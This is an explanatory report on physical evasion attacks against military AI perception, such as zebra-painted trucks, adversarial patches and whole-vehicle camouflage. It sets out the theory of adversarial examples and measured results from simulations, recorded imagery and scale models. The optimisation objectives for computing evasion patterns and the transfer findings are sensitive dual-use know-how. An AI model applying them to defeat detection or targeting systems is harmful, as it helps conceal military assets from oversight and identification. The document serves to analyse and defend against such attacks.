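# Physical evasion attacks on military perception systems, and why cyber definitions miss them

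## What a physical evasion attack is

A physical evasion attack is a change to a real object or scene that makes a trained model give a wrong answer when a sensor captures it. The change can be a coat of paint, a printed sheet or a dummy vehicle, and the attacker alters only what is in front of the sensor. Armed forces increasingly use trained models to search camera and radar images for vehicles, aircraft and people, because they collect far more imagery than their analysts can review.

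Suppose a crew repaints its supply truck, as Russian crews did with zebra stripes in Ukraine in 2026. A drone that would have detected the truck the day before now flies over it. The camera records the truck in full view and the software runs as written, but the model does not detect it. Security specialists define intrusion as entry into a computer, network or data store without permission, and nobody has done that here.

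### From the road to the operator

The model on the drone is an object detector, a program that finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and names its class. It learns to do this from training data, a large collection of pictures in which people have labelled the objects. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explains in the broadcaster RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the algorithm works out for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until the answers fit the labels, without anyone writing down what a truck is. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, points out that this process cannot separate the patterns its designers want from the ones that merely happen to be in the data. If most trucks in the pictures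 are dark green, the detector may learn to respond partly to that colour.

During the flight, the camera turns light from the truck into a grid of pixel values, which the detector processes. For each candidate box, a common detector such as YOLOv3 outputs a position and size, an objectness score from 0 to 1 (its estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). Detectors of this family multiply the objectness score by the class probability to get a confidence, and the software then discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold that the designers or users set.

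To hide the truck, the paint has to lower the detector's confidence below the threshold for keeping a box. In an invented example, the green truck gets an objectness score of 0.95 and a probability of 0.9 for "truck", which multiply to a confidence of about 0.86. The threshold is 0.5, so the detector keeps the box. After the repaint, the two numbers drop to 0.5 and 0.7. The detector still responds to the truck, but the confidence is only 0.35, so it discards the box. A threshold of 0.3 would bring the truck back, along with any sheds, rocks and shadows that score between 0.3 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces false negatives (real targets the system misses) but increases false positives (reported targets that don't exist).

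Detections above the confidence threshold go to a person or a weapon. The operator of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone in Ukrainian service, reportedly selects an object that the AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies the attack itself (RFE/RL). *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes the paint as presumably meant to get the truck through the search phase unnoticed, before any final approach begins. If the paint distorts the truck's appearance enough, the AI may never reach the level of certainty that leads to a strike.

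The attack therefore starts at the first step, on the surface of the truck, and the error passes to every later step. Ukrainian officials say that a human always authorises a strike. That rule can stop a strike on a wrongly reported object, but it doesn't help when the model never reports the truck, because nobody is asked about it. To notice the truck, a person would have to be watching the raw video, and armies buy detectors in large part to spare people that work.

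### Patches, whole-surface camouflage and decoys

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to mislead a model, that covers part of an object or the ground near it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes early examples, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that made a model misread road signs. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) considers an attacker who wears the patch in front of a surveillance camera, at whatever distance and angle the camera has. Attackers usually aim for a false negative, where the model fails to detect the person or object.

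Adversarial camouflage spreads a computed pattern over most or all of a vehicle's surface or a person's clothing, also to make the detector miss its target. It gives the designer more area to work with and makes the pattern visible from more sides. Much laboratory work instead changes an image so slightly that no human notices. This works against classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, but *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that detectors are generally more robust to it. Patches use stronger signals, but their high-contrast patterns are immediately noticeable to people.

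A decoy is a false object meant to make the other side report a real target, which is a false positive. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes a scenario in which AI searches sensor feeds for a valuable enemy asset and people check each detection. Besides wasting missiles, enough decoys would overwhelm the checkers, perhaps until they had to ignore the system altogether. However, the defender can use every exposed decoy as a new training example, whereas a truck that the detector missed leaves no record.

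Most decoys need no computation. A dummy tank that can fool a pilot may well fool a detector too, and if it does, it counts as a physical evasion attack.

An attack can also let a detector find a real object but make it put the box in the wrong place or give the object the wrong name. Van Lier and colleagues list attacks of both kinds. For a drone that hunts military trucks, reporting a truck as a civilian bus has the same effect as missing it.

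### Computed patterns, unfamiliar patterns and ordinary camouflage

The stripes on the truck could have been designed in two ways. In the first, an engineer calculates how small changes to a pattern would change a detector's output, then alters the pattern step by step to make the detector perform as badly as possible. The result is specific to that model, at least at first. In the second, a soldier paints the stripes by hand without calculating their effect on a particular model. If this pattern works, it does so because it is out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples on which the model was trained. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gives this explanation for the Russian stripes in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the university's Radionavigation Lab. He says striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model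 may fail to recognise them.

The two kinds overlap, because most computed patterns are also unfamiliar, and it is seldom possible to tell from a photograph of a painted truck which kind it shows. They still require different evidence. A laboratory result with an optimised patch is little help in predicting what a few improvised stripes will do, and the survival of a striped truck during a drone patrol does not show whether anyone can compute a pattern against that drone.

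Detectors are weak against unfamiliar paint partly because of a deliberate design choice. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses. Designers keep target classes narrow to protect civilians, but a narrow class is also more likely to exclude a repainted truck.

Attackers outside the laboratory seem to prefer simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. One case from online fraud does not show what armies do, but it is a reason not to look only for computed patterns.

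Camouflage for human eyes differs from a physical evasion attack. It hides an object from an observer who already knows what trucks and soldiers look like, usually by matching the background. According to *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition* (2022), the features that make an object stand out to a person do not carry over to AI systems, which use obscure features that depend on their training data. When the Belgian armed forces presented new camouflage clothing in April 2022, researchers ran a standard detector on a picture of the event, and it easily detected the soldiers. The Royal Military Academy's *AI – Resistant Camouflage* uses the picture to argue for new methods. A picture taken at a presentation is weak evidence about detecting soldiers in a wood, but it shows that the clothing alone does not defeat a detector.

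Conversely, stripes that confuse a model make a truck more conspicuous to people. Newdick concludes that such paint is worth having only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a sensor. Some designers now try to fool both models and people. *VFACamou* (2026) computes clothing patterns that should evade a drone's detector while matching the colours of the surroundings. This is harder because the optimiser can use only colours that fit the background.

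### Attacks that go through the computer

An attacker could also keep the same truck out of the drone's reports by leaving it green and altering the pixels after the camera has recorded them. Van Lier and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, studied this using a faint pattern laid over whole video frames. Delivering the pattern requires access to the camera hardware or its output stream, but not to the model. The researchers suggest that an attacker might gain this access through a software update, a supplier or physical access during maintenance. Each of these involves tampering with the system, which painting the truck does not.

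In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes examples in the training data so that the model learns something false before anyone deploys it. This can involve a break-in, but Lohn describes a version without one. The attacker releases harmless code that resembles a planned piece of malware, waits for an antivirus model to learn that such code is safe, and then releases the malware. The absence of an intrusion is therefore not enough to identify a physical evasion attack. A physical evasion attack differs from poisoning because it changes only the scene and leaves the finished model unaltered.

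In model stealing, an attacker copies the model's files, or sends the model enough inputs and records enough outputs to build a close imitation. This changes neither the scene nor the model, so the truck is no better hidden, though its crew may be able to use the copy to choose a better pattern.

Altering pixels is much more precise than applying paint, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker must get into the other side's computer network to change a sensor feed before the AI processes it. Once there, the attacker could corrupt the data quietly and keep its foothold, and could also launch more destructive attacks. They therefore assume an attacker who stays outside the network and must alter physical things, using stickers, paint or reflective surfaces against cameras and imaging radar, and altered transmissions against listening systems.

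The argument is a sound way to pick a realistic opponent, but digital attacks still matter. An intruder may well prefer a detector that silently overlooks trucks to a crashed network that the owner would repair within days. Zhang and colleagues call pixel manipulation a large attack surface and set it aside because it requires a cyberattack. The argument shows that a side without access to the system is limited to paint and objects, but it does not show that paint works.

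### Knowing a model and having access to it

NIST classifies what an attacker can control separately from what the attacker knows. Access and knowledge are easy to confuse because stealing a model provides both. A white-box attack is designed with full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box attack, NIST still allows the attacker to query the model and read its answers, while Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to it at all. The stricter definition fits the battlefield better because a truck crew has almost no way to submit test images to an enemy drone.

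A black-box attacker builds a substitute model, computes a pattern that fools it, and hopes the pattern also fools the real model. If it does, the attack transfers. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge helps, using a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The classifier labeled 73 percent of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it under five different assumptions about what the attacker knew.

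| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model did only ten percentage points worse. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target model's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent. These figures probably overstate how well a real attacker would do. The attacks changed every pixel digitally, which paint cannot do, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a substitute model may closely resemble the target. The experiment supports the modest claim that secrecy about a model weakens an attack without ruling it out.

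When attackers steal their knowledge of a model, the theft and the attack are separate acts. Lohn imagines attackers who want a spy drone to misidentify its targets. Without ever touching the drone, they make educated guesses about its model and break into the company that designed it to learn the rest. Other attackers might take a model from captured hardware or get it from an insider, or discover that the developers started from a published one. Breaking into the design company is an intrusion, however the law defines "access". Painting the truck, perhaps months later and in another country, still requires no intrusion, and a security team watching the drone's own network would detect neither the break-in nor the painting.

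## How a pattern changes a detector's answer: the theory

In the invented example of the repainted truck, the paint lowered the objectness score and the class probability, both of which the detector computes from pixels. The theory of adversarial examples describes how changes to the pixels can shift such numbers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person still recognises what it shows.

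### Why small changes add up

The simplest model that shows the effect computes a linear score. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by that pixel's fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get the score s. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns this score into a probability that the picture shows a truck. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The truck scores +1, which gives a probability of 0.73. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. That is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, so a person would hardly notice. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, to −1, and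 the probability falls to 0.27.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this argument in general form. If n is the number of pixels, m the average size of a weight and ε the change per pixel, an attacker can move the score by ε × m × n. With enough pixels, a tiny change to each can therefore move the score a lot. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Changing every pixel in the harmful direction raised the error rate to 99 percent.

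The attacker can also concentrate the change in a patch. Changing each pixel in a 20 by 20 square by 0.5 lowers the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is again 2. The change is now visible, but it covers only 4 percent of the picture. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced this approach by dropping the requirement that the change be invisible. Its printed patches made image classifiers report a class of the attacker's choice, regardless of what else was in the scene.

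In both cases the direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel at random, most of the changes cancel out.

| Change to the picture | Pixels changed | Change per pixel | Typical effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, in the harmful direction | 10,000 | 0.02 | −2 |
| Faint, at random | 10,000 | 0.02 | about 0.02 up or down |
| Patch, in the harmful direction | 400 | 0.5 | −2 |
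| Patch, at random | 400 | 0.5 | about 0.1 up or down |

The random rows explain why ordinary camera noise seldom makes a truck disappear, even when it is stronger than an attacker's change.

The linear model leaves out several things. A real detector passes the pixels through many layers, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and the attacker can't read it from a fixed list of weights. Instead, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the score, and recomputes it after each change to the pattern. Brightness also has limits, because a black pixel can't be made darker, and paint changes only the pixels that show the truck. Finally, a detector scores many overlapping candidate boxes and reports the truck if even one stays above the threshold.

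### What the attacker minimises

A pattern on a vehicle has to work from many positions with the same paint. Researchers therefore look for the pattern p that makes this sum as small as possible:

average over t of S(t(p)) + a × N(p) + b × V(p)

Here t stands for one set of viewing conditions (a viewpoint, a distance, a kind of light), t(p) is the picture the camera takes under those conditions, and S is the detector's score for the object. N is a penalty for colours a printer cannot make, and V is a penalty for detail a camera cannot resolve. The numbers a and b determine how much the penalties count.

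The score S can take several forms. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which attacked person detectors, used the highest objectness score in the image, since one remaining box is enough to detect the person. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) used the mean objectness of all detected objects and left out the class probability. Lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for another class, and the detector would then still report an object.

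Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the average over conditions in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and called the method expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved slightly, because the attacker had computed them for one exact picture. Athalye and colleagues drew new viewing conditions at random at every step and adjusted the pattern to work across all of them. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different sides. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso succeeded in 59 photographs.

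The conditions chosen for optimisation affect how the finished patch looks. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), the patches had to hide aeroplanes that could point in any direction when photographed from above. The optimiser rotated the patch through all angles, and the finished patterns consisted mostly of circular shapes, which look much the same at any angle.

Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and that no pattern works if the range is too wide. The method also gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range, such as fog that the designer never simulated, because the average doesn't include them.

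The penalty N discourages colours that a computer can specify but printers and paints cannot reproduce. If the optimiser relies on such colours, the printed pattern differs from the computed one. Athalye and colleagues saw large colour errors even in good commercial 3D printing and treated them as one more viewing condition. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows how much colour can matter. The researchers computed splinter-like clothing patterns from fixed sets of camouflage colours. When they kept the shapes but exchanged the colours, most of the effect disappeared.

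The penalty V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern. A camera has difficulty recording abrupt jumps between pixels, so a pattern that depends on them loses them in the photograph. Without the penalty, the optimiser also tends to produce something close to random noise rather than larger areas of similar colour. Both penalties narrow the attacker's choice, so a printable, smooth pattern can at best equal an unrestricted one in a digital test. The attacker accepts this because the unrestricted pattern would not survive printing and photography.

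Minimising the average score can favour a pattern that fails under some conditions. Suppose a truck with one pattern scores 0.1 from nine angles and 0.95 from a tenth, while a truck with another pattern scores 0.3 from all ten. The averages are 0.185 and 0.3, so the optimiser selects the first pattern. With a detection threshold of 0.5, however, only the second pattern hides the truck from every angle, and a drone circling a road will eventually reach the angle where the first one fails. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, identify such peaks as one reason why vehicle camouflage fails when conditions change, and search for the worst conditions while computing the pattern to suppress the peaks. They also attribute the failures to differences between simulated and real scenes, especially in lighting.

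Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* that corrections from different viewpoints can also partly cancel, for example when the left view requires a lighter door panel and the front view a darker one. Distance is another problem because a faraway vehicle covers few pixels, so each simulated picture corrects only scattered points on the surface.

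### Why adversarial examples exist

The objective describes how to look for a pattern, but it does not explain why trained models have such weaknesses, which researchers still disagree about.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave almost like the linear model above. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, and many small changes can then add up. If this is right, a single step along the gradient should be enough to fool the network, and harmful changes should form broad regions instead of rare pockets. Both predictions held in their experiments. A single step made one network misread 89.4 percent of handwritten digits, and the wrong answers stayed stable as the step grew.

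Later tests counted against the strict version of the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response bends between a picture and its adversarial version. Under the linear account there should be hardly any bends, but the response bent more often in the harmful direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have adversarial examples. The worked example suggests a reason. If the truck had scored +5 instead of +1, the same faint change would have left it at +3, with a probability of 0.95. The results refute the idea that a network is linear between the two pictures, but not the more modest point that many small effects can add up, since a response can bend and still fall.

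In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any property of a picture that can be expressed as a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed. Training rewards a model for using every useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. Some useful features are not robust, and an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label without changing what a person sees.

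Their main experiment tested this with pictures that looked mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary model mistook it for another class, for example a dog for a cat. They then labelled that picture "cat", although people still saw a dog, and trained a new model only on pictures made this way. The new model labelled 63.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. It should have learned nothing of value if the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first model. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model trained on those pictures still labelled 43.7 percent of the test pictures correctly.

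Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced this result but found that it covers only some adversarial examples. Others exploit blind spots of a single trained model and do not affect a second model trained the same way from a different random start. The weakest attacks often used such blind spots, while stronger ones mainly used features of the data. When the researchers applied small random shifts, rotations and colour changes to the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95 percent of the time, but about 86 percent of the examples computed not to transfer to other models went back to the correct label. A camera on a moving drone constantly makes comparable changes, so a physical attack probably has to rely on features of the data.

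Another of their results suggests that the feature account is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and attacked the model more strongly, it labelled 2.0 percent of the pictures correctly, against 61.6 percent for a model trained directly on attacked pictures. They conclude that the supposedly robust set still contains fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for causes beyond the one they demonstrated.

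A newer explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, and a change to one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this is a major cause of adversarial examples, possibly the main one, but note that the field has no consensus. For *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could control the overlap. When the networks had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In an image classifier, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. This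 work shows that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but mostly in toy networks and small classifiers. Other weaknesses may matter more in a large detector.

### Why a pattern transfers

These explanations matter to an attacker without access to the enemy's model because of what they predict about transfer. The linear account holds that different networks approximate the same simple classifier and so share its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a shallow linear model adversarial examples computed on a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. For a model built on a very different principle, the matching figure was 54.3 percent, so shared linear behaviour seems to explain a good part of transfer but not all.

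According to the feature account, models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that the original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled-looking pictures. If superposition is the cause, similar training data should also give models similar weaknesses. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5 percent to 98 percent as the training data forced separately trained networks into the same internal arrangement.

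All three accounts link transfer to similarity between models, and direct measurements mostly support this. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that two networks trained on handwritten digits shared about 25 independent harmful directions, and that different kinds of model drew the boundaries between classes in nearly the same places. But similarity cannot fully explain transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that examples may transfer well from one model to another and badly in the opposite direction, whereas similarity is the same both ways.

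Transfer depends on the pair of models, and *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that it is strongly associated with shared pretraining, meaning that both models were built from the same general-purpose network. According to the paper, a failed transfer may only mean that the attacker's substitute model was a poor match. If a military detector withstands one pattern made on a substitute, that is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand others.

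*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples transfer more widely when they are computed on models hardened by training to resist attack, apparently because these models rely more on whole objects than on local texture. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), hardened classifiers also share weaknesses, even when their designs differ. An army that hardens all its detectors in the same way could make it easier for one pattern to work against several of them. Both studies used image classifiers, so the size of these effects may differ for a drone's detector.

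### Bold patterns without a computation

The crews who painted zebra stripes on their trucks presumably had no gradient to follow, but their stripes could still lower a detector's score by more than the 0.1 or so that a random patch moves it in the linear model. That figure assumes that positive and negative weights are scattered evenly and that every pixel changes independently, whereas paint covers whole areas. If a detector has learned that trucks are dark, then darkness anywhere on the cab may count towards "truck", and a broad white stripe changes hundreds of pixels in the direction that lowers the score. Stripes can also break up the outline that the detector has learned to find.

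The painter can do this without knowing anything about the model. Striped trucks are out of distribution for almost any detector, so many detectors are likely to share this gap in their training.

A model's behavior in such a gap is hard to predict. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 1,000 pictures of random noise to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It should have given every class a low probability, but for 93.4 percent of the pictures it gave one of its ten classes a probability above one half. It classified about half of these as frogs and none as trucks, which would have been hard to guess from looking at the noise. Noise differs from a striped truck, and a detector can also report no object, but the experiment shows that unfamiliar input does not reliably lower a model's confidence. Bold stripes might lower the score for "truck", leave it unchanged, or even raise it if the model responds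 to strong edges. The same stripes could raise one detector's score and lower another's, and either detector's response could change after its owners retrain it with pictures of the stripes.

The Fraunhofer researchers provide a rough measure of how much more a computed pattern impairs a detector than an arbitrary one. They dressed rendered figures of people in random splinter patterns and in optimised patterns of the same colours. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent for how well a detector finds one class of object, was between 59 and 70 percent with the random patterns and between 26 and 29 percent with the optimised ones. When the researchers put the figures in front of new backgrounds, the detector scored 86 to 89 percent with the random patterns, so those patterns cannot have impaired it much. Camouflage colours on clothing are less striking than black and white stripes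 on a truck, so an arbitrary pattern of such stripes may lower the score more. Still, the comparison suggests that a computed pattern is more reliable against a known model than one that is merely bold.

### The limits of a calculation

Theory can establish that patterns which mislead a given detector exist, and it gives good reasons why some also mislead detectors the attacker has never seen. It does not establish whether a particular pattern will still work on a particular road. *AdvScene* (2026) stresses that a patch is fixed once someone has put it up, while the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings keep changing. The average in the objective covers only the conditions the designer thought of and could simulate.

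If a layer of dust halves the contrast of the 400-pixel patch, each pixel changes by 0.25 instead of 0.5. The score then falls from +1 to 0 and the probability to 0.5, which leaves the truck exactly on the borderline. Motion blur mixes neighbouring colours, and at long range a single pixel may cover several stripes and record only their average. Outdoor trials have measured this loss of effect. The calculation assumes that dust halves the contrast; the actual loss must be measured on a dirty truck with a real camera.

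## Simulations, recorded images and scale models

The easiest way to test a pattern is to paste it into existing photographs. The researcher doesn't have to print anything or borrow an aircraft, and can run the detector on the same picture with and without the pattern.

### Patches pasted onto aircraft

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, a 2020 study by TNO and its partners, used recorded images to examine how to hide large military assets from drones. Camouflage nets are awkward to use on something as big as an aircraft and may leave its outline recognisable. The researchers took aerial pictures from Google Earth and satellites, computed patches on 2,200 sections that showed aircraft, and tested them on another 850. The attack was white-box and targeted YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector.

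A patch on a wing hides part of the aircraft whatever its pattern, so the researchers compared each computed patch with a patch of random coloured noise in the same place. The table gives the detector's average precision in both cases.

| Patch | Share of the box round the aircraft | With random noise | With the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 53% | 6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94% | 38% |
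| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 1.1% together | 95% | 49% |
| Small, in muted colours | 1% | 94% | 77% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99% | 83% |

The large patch gave the lowest score, but noise of the same size lowered it about half as much. The small patch is better evidence that the computation matters, because noise in its place had almost no effect. Using muted colours, which attract less attention, or placing the patch on the ground next to the aircraft would make it more practical, but each change made it much less effective. When the researchers shrank the large pattern to the size of the small one, it was also less effective than the pattern computed at that size, with a score of 70 percent against 38.

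Average precision combines results across all confidence thresholds, so an operator cannot tell from it how many aircraft the system would miss at a given threshold. In the study, when the threshold was set so that one in five detections was false, the detector found none of the aircraft that carried the large patch.

The researchers treated the detector's own results on the clean pictures as the correct answers, so its clean score is 100 percent by definition and any aircraft it missed in those pictures are not counted. They did not print a patch or test one on a real aircraft. They expected a real patch to have a similar effect because printed patches had worked for hiding people.

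### Recorded vehicles at long range

In 2024, van Lier and colleagues examined whether one pattern can work regardless of an object's type, orientation, position and scale. They used public recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the recordings show it from every side. The recordings cover distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, but the study used only those up to 4,500. A visible-light camera filmed by day, and a mid-wave infrared camera filmed by day and night.

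The pattern was faint and covered the whole frame, so this was a digital attack, not a physical one. The study is still useful because its vehicles, sensors and distances are closer to military practice than those in most academic work, which uses cars.

The researchers trained YOLOv3 on the recordings and used full knowledge of the model to compute the pattern, which changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps. They measured mean average precision, which averages the scores across classes. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together.

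A pattern computed only on daytime infrared pictures of vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the average score at the other seven distances from 55 to 7 percent. Random noise of the same strength left it at 55 percent. When the researchers shuffled the pattern's pixels, the score was 46 percent, so most of the effect came from their arrangement. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95 percent across distances, but the median of the paper's own figures is 90 percent. The drop from 10 percent to zero at 4,500 metres means little because the detector hardly worked at that distance even without an attack.

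A pattern computed on only the BMP-2 and the SUV also lowered the average score for the other seven vehicles, from 62 to 2 percent in daytime infrared. It was weaker in visible light, where the average fell from 70 to 19 percent and the detector still scored 41 percent on the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier.

Changing the sensor had a much larger effect than changing the distance or the vehicle. The table shows how much each pattern reduced the score.

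| Pattern computed on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each sensor had its own YOLOv3 model, so testing a pattern on another sensor also meant testing it on another model, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. An attacker would usually face both changes at once. Paint would probably be even less effective than this pattern in the infrared, where the camera mainly records heat, not colour.

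The recordings include no rain or haze. Van Lier and colleagues also note that they do not know how the pattern would affect more accurate detectors, and that it cannot work against systems that find vehicles by their movement without deep learning.

### What knowledge of the model is worth

In both TNO studies, the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. For each level of knowledge, the table shows what the attacker still had to make before computing an attack and how far the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 73 percent.

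| What the attacker knows | What the attacker must still make | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | Nothing | 65 points |
| Training data and architecture | A substitute model | 63 points |
| Training data only | A substitute with a guessed architecture | 57 points |
| Architecture only | A data set and a substitute | 58 points |
| Neither (black-box) | A data set and a substitute with a guessed architecture | 55 points |

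Zhang and colleagues rank the levels in this order, from most to least knowledge, but the losses do not fall at every step. The attacker who knew only the architecture did one percentage point better than the one who knew only the training data. That gap is 100 of the 10,000 test pictures. A different random start for the models could plausibly produce a gap of that size, so it is not a basis for deciding whether the architecture or the training data deserves more protection.

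An attacker who knew the training data gained 2 points over the black-box attacker, and one who knew the architecture gained 3, but one who knew both gained 8. Stealing the parameters as well added only 2 more.

These numbers should not guide decisions about a real targeting system. CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels and show a single object, so the classifier never has to find a vehicle in a landscape. The researchers chose a three-layer network because it was quick to train, and publicly available models are much more accurate on the same pictures. The black-box attacker's own data apparently came from the same public collection as the defender's. A real attacker would have to photograph vehicles with different cameras in different places, which could widen the gap between 65 and 55 points. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the measurement on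 the models it uses.

### Painted cars in a simulator and on a table

Paint that covers a whole vehicle is harder to test with existing photographs, because each viewpoint shows a different part of the pattern. Researchers instead apply the pattern to a three-dimensional car model in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and take pictures from all sides.

Liang and colleagues computed a pattern for an Audi E-Tron with full knowledge of the YOLOv3 detector. The pattern cut the detector's average precision from 90 to 2 percent, averaged over all sides of the car and eight camera angles from ground level to 60 degrees above it. With five earlier patterns, average precision was between 13 and 87 percent. The new pattern also worked in fog, in rain and at night, and at distances from 5 to 15 metres. It was least effective in bright noon sun, when average precision was 5 percent.

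YOLOv3 scored 13 percent on the painted car at ground level, but zero from 15 degrees upwards. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tyres, which the pattern does not cover and which are a strong cue for a car. A drone usually looks down at a steeper angle, which would favour the attacker. However, YOLOv3 was trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and scored only 45 percent on the unpainted car at 60 degrees. A detector trained on aerial pictures would be harder to fool.

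Lou and colleagues tried to make the simulation more realistic. They reconstructed the car and its surroundings from pictures with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Their version stores a surface's colour separately from the light falling on it, so the same paint can be rendered under different lighting during optimisation. They tested the finished pattern on 4,320 CARLA pictures covering six kinds of weather and four distances up to 20 metres. The score of YOLOv3, the model they had used to compute the pattern, fell from 53 to 2 percent.

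They then printed the pattern on stickers, put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, and took about 1,200 photographs at three light levels. YOLOv3 scored 91 percent on the bare model car and 28 percent on the patterned one. Without the pattern, the detector scored higher on the photographs than on the simulated pictures, so the fairest comparison is relative. The pattern cut the detector's score by 96 percent in the simulator and by 69 percent in the photographs.

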